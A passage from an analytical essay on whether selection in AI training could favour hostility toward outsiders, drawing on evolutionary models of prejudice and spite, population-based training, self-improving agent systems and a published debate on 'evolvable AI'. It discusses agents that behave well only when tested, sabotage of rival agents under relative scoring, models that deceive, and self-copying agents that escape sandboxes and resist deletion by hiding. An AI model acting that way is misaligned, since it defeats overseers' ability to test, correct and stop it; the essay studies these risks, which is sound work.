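where r is the player's basic willingness to help and s is how strongly it responds to the group's record. Suppose r is 0, s is 1 and one member of a group of ten refuses to help. The player's chance of helping drops from 100% to 90% for all ten members, so the one that refused bears only a tenth of the penalty. In larger groups it bears even less, and refusing becomes harder to deter. When help is worth five times what it costs, players help members of a group more often than not only if they deal with about ten of them or fewer. When it is worth twenty times the cost, the limit is about 50.

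How many others a player judges by group depends on the cost of memory. When help was worth five times its cost, players judged everyone individually if the model's memory-cost parameter was below 0.0001. As the parameter rose from there to 0.5, they judged more players by group and used broader groups. Above 0.5, they kept track of nobody individually. At moderate memory costs, players usually helped the groups they stereotyped. But when Stewart and Raihani suddenly halved the value of help, these players could switch from mostly helping other groups to mostly refusing to help them.

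### Reputation and prejudice

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, show that prejudice can evolve even when agents can look up a stranger's public reputation instead of relying on their own memory. They simulated 100 agents, usually in five equal sub-populations, that could help one another, with the recipient gaining more than the helper lost. Each agent had a reputation from −5 to 5, which rose when it helped and fell when it refused to help an agent of equal or higher reputation. The rule that came to dominate was to help anyone whose reputation was at least as good as one's own.

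Each agent also inherits a level of prejudice, α, between 0 and 1, and multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − α before comparing it with its own. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 3 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. The agent helps if α is 0, but if α is 0.5, it treats the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. The agent's own group, the agents in its sub-population with the same α, accepts the refusal as justified, but the agent's reputation falls among everyone else.

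Prejudiced agents give up nothing to help outsiders, but they lose some help from outsiders. This benefits them if most of the help they get comes from their own group. When the simulation let agents evolve whom they met and whom they copied, prejudice became established within 10,000 generations, and agents came to meet and copy mainly members of their own group.

Whitaker and colleagues then fixed these two habits to see how each affected prejudice. Three quite different combinations produced about the same amount of cooperation:

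| Meetings within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

A population can cooperate without being prejudiced. Prejudice could spread when at least 20% of meetings were within the group. When agents copied successful agents from the whole population, average prejudice was lower at every level of contact, although highly prejudiced agents still appeared occasionally. Prejudice also spread more easily when one of two sub-populations was much smaller, because agents in the smaller one quickly copied an advantageous prejudice, which then spread to the larger one.

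Once established, prejudice was hard to reverse. In a population that started out fully prejudiced, prejudice declined substantially only when 90% of meetings were with outsiders and there were several sub-populations. With more sub-populations, the few unprejudiced agents that arose by mutation were more likely to find unprejudiced outsiders who would help them.

Whitaker and colleagues describe prejudice toward outsiders as hostility, but their agents, like Hammond and Axelrod's, can only withhold help. Their formula multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − α, where α is the agent's level of prejudice. This moves bad reputations as well as good ones closer to zero, so a prejudiced agent thinks better of a disreputable outsider than an unprejudiced agent does. A fully prejudiced agent treats every outsider's reputation as 0, which is closer to ignoring what outsiders have done than to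 disliking them.

The simulation also assumes that everyone can see every reputation. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, found that sharing reputations only within groups encourages favouritism. Purely private opinions can be worse still. According to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, agents that disagree about one another's reputations may see justified refusals as unjustified, until cooperation collapses.

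### A model in which agents avoid their own group

Agents might turn away from their own group if its members are dangerous. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A Price Paid for Our Internal Strife*, simulated 7,500 individuals in 50 groups on a grid where food could run out. A hungry individual tried to move to a neighbouring site with enough food. If the site was occupied, it could fight the occupant or leave it alone, and every fight killed one of the two. Each individual inherited separate tendencies to avoid fighting members of its own group and to avoid fighting outsiders.

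Wu and colleagues varied the invader's risk of dying in fights with its own group and with outsiders. When the risk from its own group was 3% or 8%, individuals evolved to avoid outsiders more if the risk from outsiders was 30% or 50%, and to avoid their own group more if the risk from outsiders was 10% or less. When the risk from their own group reached 10%, they evolved to avoid their own group more, however dangerous outsiders were. The researchers conclude that violence within a group can lead its members to prefer outsiders.

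In the simulation, an invader that avoids a defender also spares its life, so an individual that avoids groupmates more than outsiders is readier to attack outsiders. If the invader's risk of dying in a fight is 10%, the defender dies in the other 90% of fights. The behaviour that Wu and colleagues call a preference for outsiders is therefore a greater readiness to kill them for food.

Fear also cannot easily explain why individuals avoided groupmates more than outsiders even when attacking an outsider meant certain death. Kinship might explain part of it. Offspring join one parent's group, so fighting a groupmate may mean killing a relative, and selection could favour sparing groupmates. The simulation does not separate the effect of kinship from that of the danger to the invader.

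### When discrimination persists

Across the models in which agents can only give or withhold help, discrimination generally persists when tags are reliable, agents copy or descend from those around them, few agents move, and information about individuals is scarce or ignored.

| Condition | Discrimination persists | Discrimination declines |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of tags on Hammond and Axelrod's grid | 0.5% of offspring have a different tag from their parent | 30% or more do |
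| Number of neighbours on the same grid | 4 to 14 | More than 16, or random partners |
| Movement per cycle (De and colleagues) | None | More than 2% of agents |
| Cost of remembering individuals (Stewart and Raihani) | Above 0.0001, with ever broader groups | Below 0.0001 |
| Meetings within the group (Whitaker and colleagues) | 20% or more | Less than 20%, especially if agents copy from the whole population |

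Discrimination can fall without outsiders getting more help. When partners are random, or agents have too many neighbours or move too much, selfish agents take over and insiders lose help too. Agents that keep moderate contact and can remember individuals do better, because they can refuse to help those who never help without refusing everyone with the same tag.

The agreement also depends on the prisoner's dilemma, in which helping an outsider who gives nothing back always leaves the helper worse off. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) uses the snowdrift game instead. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift both benefit if either of them digs, so a driver whose partner refuses still does better to dig than to stay stuck. Two ethnocentric agents with different tags would both refuse and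 get nothing. Helping everyone became the dominant strategy when helpers gave up little, tags were numerous and uninhabitable sites were scattered across the grid. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, by contrast, more tags make ethnocentric agents more successful, because a shared tag becomes a better sign of kinship.

Making one tag unreliable may not end discrimination if agents can use another. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) let agents change their cultural group during their lives, and these changeable markers replaced fixed ethnic tags in defining the in-group. Similarly, if a developer removed team names from a population of agents, the agents might start to recognise their teammates by style. Language models may also respond to group labels for reasons unrelated to selection, such as patterns in the human writing they learn from, and changing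 who meets or copies whom would not remove those influences.

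## When AI training rewards harming rivals

The raiders and the warlike groups gained from harming others because their victims were competing with them for places in the next generation. AI training creates the same incentive only if agents compete to be copied and can damage their competitors. Many training methods make agents compete to be copied, but few let them damage each other.

### What developers score, copy and change

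An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidates, such as programs. It copies some of them with changes, scores the copies and uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined this procedure with ordinary learning. They trained between 10 and 80 game-playing networks in parallel. Each had its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Every network went through the same cycle:

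1. The network plays and learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its internal weights so that actions that earned reward become more likely.
2. The training program scores the network by its average reward over the last ten games.
3. After at least a million steps, the program checks the network's rank. If it is in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
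4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and learning resumes.

In another version, the program compares the network with another chosen at random and copies that one if it scores significantly higher. On a set of 3D tasks, population-based training raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level. The networks played separately, so none could affect another's score.

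In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), thirty agents played Capture the Flag against one another, two against two, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. A team scores by carrying the other team's flag to its own base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. For each match, the program drew players of similar skill from the population, so two agents could be teammates in one match and opponents in the next.

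Each agent learned from its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of game event, such as tagging an opponent. The program rated each agent by whether its teams won. From time to time, it took two agents and estimated from their ratings how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent received the stronger one's network, reward table and settings, with small random changes.

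Most systems that evolve code now use language models to make the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. The system gives a language model one program to improve, along with other successful ones, then runs the new program and stores it with its score. According to Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has become a core part of Google's infrastructure, and the company is now offering it to other businesses.

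Other systems evolve the agents themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and the code that controls its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well on a coding benchmark and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts and edits a copy of its code. The system keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%.

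Later systems change what the agents control or how the system picks parents. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, although in the main experiments they could not change how they were scored or how parents were chosen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses the productivity of an agent's whole lineage to guide evolution. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a group of parents produces a new group of the same size, which is closer to how colonies reproduce. But members improve by sharing records of their work, and groups do not attack one another.

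Core War, a programming game from 1984, rewards programs for attacking each other. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and the last one running wins. A warrior can crash an opponent by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent will execute it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to alter warriors and scored each new one in battles against the champions of all earlier rounds. A new warrior replaced an existing one that behaved similarly if the new one scored higher. The best warrior of each round joined the champions and stayed unchanged in later rounds.

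| System | Unit copied | What decides copying | Do teams stay together? | Do competitors for copying meet? | Can they identify each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training on single-player games | Network and settings | Game score, compared with other networks | No teams | No | No |
| Capture the Flag | Network, reward table and settings | Wins against other agents | No, new teams every match | Yes | They can tell the sides apart, but sides change every match |
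| AlphaEvolve | Program | Score from the user's function, compared with other programs | No teams | No | No, though the language model sees other programs' code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Benchmark score and number of offspring, compared with other agents | No teams | No | No |
| Digital Red Queen | Warrior | Results against past champions, compared with similar warriors | No teams | No, new warriors fight only past champions | No, but some can search memory for opponents |

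In all five systems, copying depends on how a candidate compares with others, so scoring is relative even where the test never changes. For example, a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine would become a parent more often if its competitors' benchmark scores fell. It has no incentive to sabotage them only because it has no access to them.

Such separation can fail. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's scoring function, but its programs sometimes get undeserved high scores, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data. This harms no competitor, but it shows that selection can produce unintended ways of raising a score. In a shared environment, these could include damaging other candidates.

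### How much harm relative scoring rewards

Suppose N agents compete for a fixed number of copies, and an agent leaves more copies the further its score is above the average. One agent gives up c points to take d points from a single rival. Its own score falls by c and the average falls by (c + d)/N, so its score relative to the average changes by

−c + (c + d)/N = [d − (N − 1)c]/N

This is positive only if d > (N − 1)c.

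| Competitors | Cost to attacker | Harm to rival | Change in average | Attacker's change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents | 1 | 10 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| 20 agents | 1 | 30 | −1.55 | +0.55 |
| 2 teams | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

With 20 agents, training rewards harming a rival only if the harm exceeds 19 times what the attacker loses, because the 18 bystanders also benefit from the rival's loss and lose nothing themselves. If the developer divides the same agents into two teams and copies whole teams, there are no bystanders, and the harm need only exceed the attacker's loss. With ten teams, it must exceed nine times that loss.

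The calculation assumes that the rival cannot retaliate, that the attacker gains no resources from the attack, and that the rival and the bystanders are equally likely to be copies of the attacker. It also assumes that each attack affects only one rival. If an agent could give up c points to slow down a server that all 19 rivals use, and each rival lost d points as a result, the agent would gain whenever d > c. Relative scoring therefore rewards damage to shared resources much more readily than attacks on single rivals.

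An attacker that meets the condition loses points but leaves more copies, so Patel and colleagues would class the attack as selfish, not spiteful. They found that such harm can be most extreme in small populations, where the attacker gets a larger share of the benefit from reduced competition. In the bargaining game modeled in *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite also became rarer in larger populations when selection was strong.

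Whether selection favours harming rivals depends partly on how many agents compete for the same places, which may be far fewer than the whole population. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) showed that many earlier models in which spite evolved had implicitly assumed local competition. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea in bacteria and found that selection favoured spiteful strains more when competition was local. AlphaEvolve's design draws on models that divide a population into "islands" to preserve variety. If programs could interfere with others on their island, this division would make selection more likely to favour sabotage.

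### How the copying rule changes the result

Competition is most local when each contest decides which contestant copies the other. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled hawks and doves competing for a resource worth 1. Two doves get half each, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks fight, leaving each with −½ on average. If spread depends on average results across the population, hawks stop spreading when they make up half of it. If it depends on the result of each meeting, a hawk beats every dove it meets 1 to 0 and replaces it. Hawks then take over even a very large population, although everyone would be better off in a population of doves.

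A small amount of one-on-one competition can be enough for hawks to take over. Morgan and Steiglitz also simulated 1,000 individuals competing for a resource worth 0.4, where the harm from a fight was 0.6. When selection depended only on population averages, the number of hawks settled at 667. It rose to 815 when the result of each one-on-one meeting had a weight of 10%, and at 20% the whole population became hawks.

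Population-based training does not usually work this way, even when it compares agents in pairs, because the program picks the second agent at random. An agent that has harmed one rival has only a 1 in N − 1 chance of being compared with it. As before, selection then favors the harm only if, on average, the rival loses more than N − 1 times what the agent itself loses by inflicting it. A developer who had two agents fight and then overwrote the loser with the winner would recreate Morgan and Steiglitz's model. Capture the Flag is less extreme because its ratings combine many matches.

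The result also changes if the developer keeps only the top half. Suppose that among 20 agents, the tenth has 52 points, the eleventh has 50 and the twelfth has 47. The eleventh can give up 1 point to make the tenth lose 4, only four times as much. This puts the eleventh ahead by 49 to 48 and saves it from deletion. The same attack would not help the agent in fifteenth place, which would still be in the bottom half, or the agent in third place, which was already safe.

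An agent can exploit the cutoff only if it knows roughly where it ranks and which rival to attack. Suppose all 20 agents have equal chances of surviving and one attacks another at random. If both agents' losses are small, the attack raises the attacker's chance of survival only if the rival loses more than 19 times as much as the attacker. Even if the attack eliminated the rival and the attacker lost nothing, the attacker's chance would rise only from 10 in 20 to 10 in 19, or by less than three percentage points. Hiding scores and identities would therefore make targeted sabotage harder without changing what the developer rewards.

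If the developer copies every agent that reaches a fixed standard, harming a rival brings no gain by itself, because the attacker loses c points and the standard becomes no easier to reach. Harming a rival can still benefit the attacker if it frees resources. Suppose an attacker loses 1 point by crashing a rival but gains computing time worth 3. It comes out 2 points ahead whether or not anyone compares it with the rival, just as robber bees gain honey whatever happens to the colony they rob. If more agents reach the standard than the developer has room to copy, the standard is also no longer fixed in practice.

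### Three routes to hostility

Training could make AI agents hostile if the task rewards defeating opponents, if relative scoring rewards sabotage in an otherwise peaceful task, or if hostility is linked to something else that training rewards. Each of these possibilities needs separate evidence.

Competitive games produce hostile behaviour. Core War warriors crash their opponents, and the Capture the Flag agents tagged opponents with 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for human players. Training also changed these agents' reward tables. The weight on picking up the enemy flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. The agents thus got more reward for a hostile act itself, in addition to any benefit to their team.

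It is hard to say how much of this was due to selection for tagging. The program copies an agent's network, settings and all its rewards together, so a reward can spread because the agent that had it won for other reasons. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues observed that an agent that gets lucky while exploring can spread quickly through the population. Unlike honeybee reproduction, this copying doesn't reshuffle traits, so useful ones are copied along with the rest.

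The hostility in Capture the Flag also depended more on the rules of the match than on any lasting group. Teams changed every match, so an agent that always attacked a particular lineage would sometimes have attacked its own teammates. The program matched players of similar skill, so an agent could also face exact copies of itself as opponents. If teams of copies had stayed together, agents could have learned to identify opponents by a marker of shared descent.

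Sabotage under relative scoring requires none of these rules. For example, coding agents with separate tasks might share a server, and one might delete another's files to improve its own rank. But candidates in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine run separately, so their results cannot show whether sabotage would evolve. The derivation shows when sabotage would be advantageous, but a variant that sabotages others must also arise. Agents with tools could probably produce such variants more easily than short programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets the language model that develops programs use tools to run its own experiments, whereas AlphaEvolve and similar systems by default produce each candidate in a single response without such tools.

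### Outsiders whom agents never meet

Hostility toward humans is the hardest to explain by direct selection. If agents never meet humans during training, how they would treat humans cannot affect their scores, so selection cannot act on it directly. Their behaviour toward humans can still change as a correlated trait if it has the same cause as something that does affect their scores.

Suppose half the agents in a population attack anything that lacks their team's marker, and the other half attack only players that carry the rival team's marker. In training, every player carries one marker or the other, so both rules produce the same actions and scores, and selection favors neither. Which rule becomes more common depends on chance and on which one the network learns more easily. If an unmarked human then appears, agents with the first rule attack and agents with the second do not.

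*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can change without being rewarded. In a simple simulation, the researchers rewarded actions for their quality and gave them a second trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, and the Price equation closely matched the change. If no action displayed the trait, it could not change. For an agent that has never met humans, the relevant trait would be one it does display, such as attacking strangers, which might later extend to people.

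Evolved hostility can extend to strangers. In the game Core War, where programs called warriors fight each other, each warrior evolved for a single round against one opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written warriors. Over further rounds against a growing set of champions, warriors became better at beating human-written opponents they had never met. But every other program in Core War is an enemy, so warriors gained nothing by sparing an opponent and never had to distinguish outsiders from insiders.

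The Capture the Flag agents trained only with one another, but Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues then had them play both with and against humans. The agents were able to cooperate with their human teammates. The only humans who beat a pair of agents in the tournament had an agent as their teammate, and they won about 5% of those matches. The agents therefore did not treat humans as enemies simply because they were unfamiliar. But every human was either a teammate or an opponent, so the experiment did not test how agents would treat a bystander or a supervisor.

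### How ordinary reinforcement learning differs

Most reinforcement learning adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many. Agents don't compete for a place in the next generation, so an agent gains nothing by weakening another unless its reward depends on doing so.

Even answers from the same network can compete. GRPO, the method used in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, has a language model produce several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The Price equation can describe this relative scoring by treating each answer as an individual. But the model usually produces the answers separately, so one cannot lower another's score. They also all come from one network, so no rival lineage could benefit from sabotage.

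Reinforcement learning can produce hostility even without selection among agents when the reward depends on beating an opponent. For example, a single network that trains against copies of itself can learn to attack opponents. In Capture the Flag, reinforcement learning taught the agents to play, while selection copied successful agents and adjusted their rewards and settings. Aggression in a trained agent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that selection between agents or teams produced it.

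Correlated traits can also spread without a population. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning encourages models to seek whatever their grader rewards, because this strategy works under almost any scoring rule. It cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader increased during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. A model with this trait might harm or help the same outsider, depending on which it expected the grader to reward.

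## Whether AI selection resembles breeding or evolution in the wild

In the training systems described so far, a developer's program selects which agents to copy. Breeders similarly choose which dogs and hens reproduce, and they have made many animals tamer this way. If developers can do the same, they can stop hostility toward outsiders from spreading even where it would help an agent win. Hendrycks doubts that developers have so much freedom, because they compete with one another.

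### From competition to selfish agents

The argument in Hendrycks has roughly five steps:

1. AI agents meet Lewontin's requirements for selection: variation, unequal copying and heredity.
2. Competition between companies and between armies decides which agents spread. A developer who rejects an effective but unscrupulous agent loses ground to one who uses it.
3. Agents with weaker constraints are often more effective. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it.
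4. Selection therefore favours selfish agents, which spread their own information at the expense of others.
5. AI agents share more information with one another than with humans, so their selfishness will include favouring other AIs over humans.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He counts a bee that dies stinging an intruder as selfish from the standpoint of information, because the relatives it saves carry the same information. He also counts an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed, even if it has no concept of what a human is. But that AI would do the same work if the worker had never existed, so it is not attacking anyone.

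The fifth step is the argument from kinship, which supports favouritism but not hostility. Hendrycks also argues that groups of AIs will outcompete mixed groups unless the humans add something, and that very capable AIs will gain little from trading favours with people. These are reasons to exclude humans, not to harm them. (The paper also states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, when help spreads only if the ratio is lower.)

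Hendrycks accepts that people choose which agents to build and use, much as breeders choose animals, but thinks competition dictates most of their choices. On this view, someone who picks agents for their competitiveness is only carrying out natural selection. A careful developer also cannot stop others from building more selfish agents, and society may come to depend on some agents too heavily to withdraw them.

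### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first step needs only Lewontin's requirements, which dog breeding also meets. The fourth step relies on what selection tends to produce in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. They agree that blind selection usually favours selfishness, but they see no reason to expect the same from selection that people direct.

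Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. Some concern copying, such as how accurate it is and whether reproductive cells are separate from the rest of the body. Others concern whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich also consider how many sources an individual inherits from and whether anyone directs the process. The table applies these dimensions to two kinds of AI selection.

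| Dimension | Animals in the wild | Laboratory training run | Agents copying themselves on open networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact, apart from deliberate changes | Probably almost exact, so variation needs another source |
| Changes between generations | Mostly small and random | Small random steps in population-based training, purposeful rewrites in AlphaEvolve | Possibly large rewrites by the agents themselves |
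| Sources of inheritance | One or two parents | One parent in population-based training, while AlphaEvolve also draws on other programs | Possibly many, including public code |
| Separate reproductive cells | Yes | No, population-based training also copies what a network has learned | No, if agents copy their memories |
| Small changes have small effects | Usually | Depends on the task | Unknown |
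| Success depends on own traits | Largely | Largely, though luck plays a part | Partly, since an agent may chance upon a poorly guarded server |
| Who decides what to copy | Nobody | The developer | Nobody, if humans have lost control |

Neither kind of AI selection closely resembles evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages constantly borrow improvements from one another. Borrowing should also weaken selection for hostility between teams, because rival teams that keep taking each other's code become more alike, as groups did through migration in Choi and Bowles's war model. But borrowing can also speed up adaptation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares it to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from other lineages.

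Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is whether intelligent agents direct the process. The two kinds of AI selection also differ most on this dimension.

### What breeders get

Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out selfish or deceitful AI systems in a similar way. They call today's systems domesticated because humans control their reproduction, which is the criterion biologists most often apply to animals. House cats only partly meet it, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it more fully, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

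Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people bred some fighting dogs to be vicious, at least toward other animals and people other than their owners. Such dogs are loyal to insiders and hostile to outsiders because their breeders wanted them to be. An army could breed AI agents for lethality just as deliberately.

Breeders can also get aggression they don't want. Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. If breeders select the individual hens that lay the most eggs, they may pick those that lay well because they drive their cage mates away from the food. In the 1990s, the American geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole families instead. He housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected it according to how the group performed. Within a few generations, annual deaths in the shared cages fell from about two-thirds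 of the hens to less than a tenth.

Controlling reproduction was therefore not enough to prevent the pecking, and it mattered a great deal whether the breeder judged hens individually or in groups. Kinship probably helped reduce the pecking too, since each cage held relatives. Developers who worry about sabotage within a team of agents could likewise score the whole team rather than each agent.

The experiment did not test how the hens treated strangers. Groups competed for places in the next generation, but hens could not reach those in other cages, so a group could not gain by attacking its rivals. The groups were like the colonies in Twyman and Gardner's model in this respect. If neighbouring groups had shared a feeding trough, the same method might have favoured hens that were gentle with their cage mates and fierce toward hens from other groups.

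### Whether a market can act as a breeder

Boudry and Friederich cite other dangerous technologies in response to the worry that competition might produce AI agents nobody chose, even if each developer wants docile ones. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition between providers would erode its standards.

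Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, whereas nuclear engineers can concentrate on well-understood faults such as a loss of coolant. AI systems are also opaque, even to their builders. But plant breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes as a result. The philosophers think such ignorance makes accidents more likely but does not favour selfishness.

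Aviation is a poor guide to the treatment of outsiders, however. Passengers insist on safe planes because they would die in a crash. A company that buys a ruthless negotiating agent may profit while its suppliers bear the harm, so its purchases would favour agents that are docile toward their owner and harsh toward everyone else. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because a reactor threatens neighbours who may not be customers, and its safety depended heavily on regulation. Boudry and Friederich count regulation and liability among the pressures that shape AI, but outsiders would have to rely on these for most of their protection.

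The disagreement about markets can partly be tested by experiment, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) investigates it by evolving the prompts of language-model agents.

### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens the breeder

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal *PNAS* on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the team considers the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe.

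AI developers select for cognitive ability, which animal breeders mostly left alone. Breeding a cow to give more milk does not make it better at escaping. But humans control other species largely because humans are smarter, so selecting AI for cognitive ability would also increase its ability to evade control, as a correlated trait. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* includes a diagram of this argument, in which control holds steady as breeders improve livestock but erodes as AI scores higher on benchmarks.

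Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that greater ability brings no wish to dominate. Chess programs now far outplay every human and are no harder to control than before. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence alone creates hostility, but a weaker one to Müller's team, whose argument is about how well humans can control a system that starts to behave badly. A chess program can't plan anything outside the game, so its skill is weak evidence about agents that can write software and recognise when they are being tested.

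Müller's team also argues that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a developer has 100 agents, of which 90 are harmless and 10 would harm outsiders. A test exposes 8 of the 10, and the developer deletes them. The other 2 behave well whenever they are tested, so they survive and now make up about 2% of the population. What happens next depends on whether harming outsiders helps an agent get copied:

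| Copies left by the undetected agents | Share after 20 rounds | Share after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| As many as harmless agents | 2% | 2% |
| 10% more than harmless agents | 13% | 50% |

Testing removes most of the harmful agents at first, but it cannot stop the rest from spreading if they have an advantage. The example assumes that the developer never improves the test. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour. However, retraining can only correct behaviour that a developer has detected. Boudry also notes that a Darwinian account would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and nobody in this exchange offers evidence that this has happened.

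*PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a commentary in July 2026, together with a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this but points out that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour and knew nothing about genes. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fault in a widely used AI agent is present in every copy, whereas a dog that turns on a stranger is only one animal.

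The two sides also disagree about whether language models really deceive. Boudry argues that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, while a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. On his view, its lies imitate those in human writing. If that is right, selection did not produce the lies, but that does not help the people they mislead. Once users or companies copy the models that mislead people most profitably, deception affects which models spread.

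### When nobody controls the copying

Tierra, a simulation that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, shows what can evolve when humans set no goal. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News describes how some became parasites, which skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Selection produced this exploitation without any help from a programmer. It was less likely to favor destruction, because a parasite that wipes out its hosts loses the programs it depends on.

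Müller's team thinks AI development is gradually moving toward this kind of ecosystem and cites the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry counters that humans chose the benchmarks that largely decide which agents become parents. Boudry is right about who controls copying in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The comparison to breeding is harder to make for models that anyone can download and modify. Müller's team wrote that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors deciding what to copy, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and their different aims produced great variety. Diverse aims should make it less likely that all AI lineages turn selfish.

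That answer assumes that the breeders want different things. If every company wants an agent that outbids its rivals' agents, thousands of separate choices will favor the same traits. Boudry also concedes that some people will breed agents for attack, but he blames the harm on their intentions rather than on blind evolution. That distinction matters little to the victims, but it matters for prevention because laws can deter a human breeder but not a process that nobody directs.

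Self-copying agents would remove the breeder. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They agree that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites a recent case in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that confinement can fail, but the escaped agents would evolve only if they also copied themselves and met Lewontin's requirements.

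In that situation, selection could act directly on how agents treat humans, because the people trying to remove self-copying agents would control much of what limits copying, including the computers, the electricity and the decision to delete. Agents that kept these people from stopping them would leave more copies. Attacking them is one way to do this, but hiding may work better, and being useful might work better still. Bacteria that resist antibiotics, for example, survive without harming the doctor who prescribed the drug. The ecosystem scenario therefore gives a much stronger reason to expect agents that resist control than agents that seek out humans to harm.

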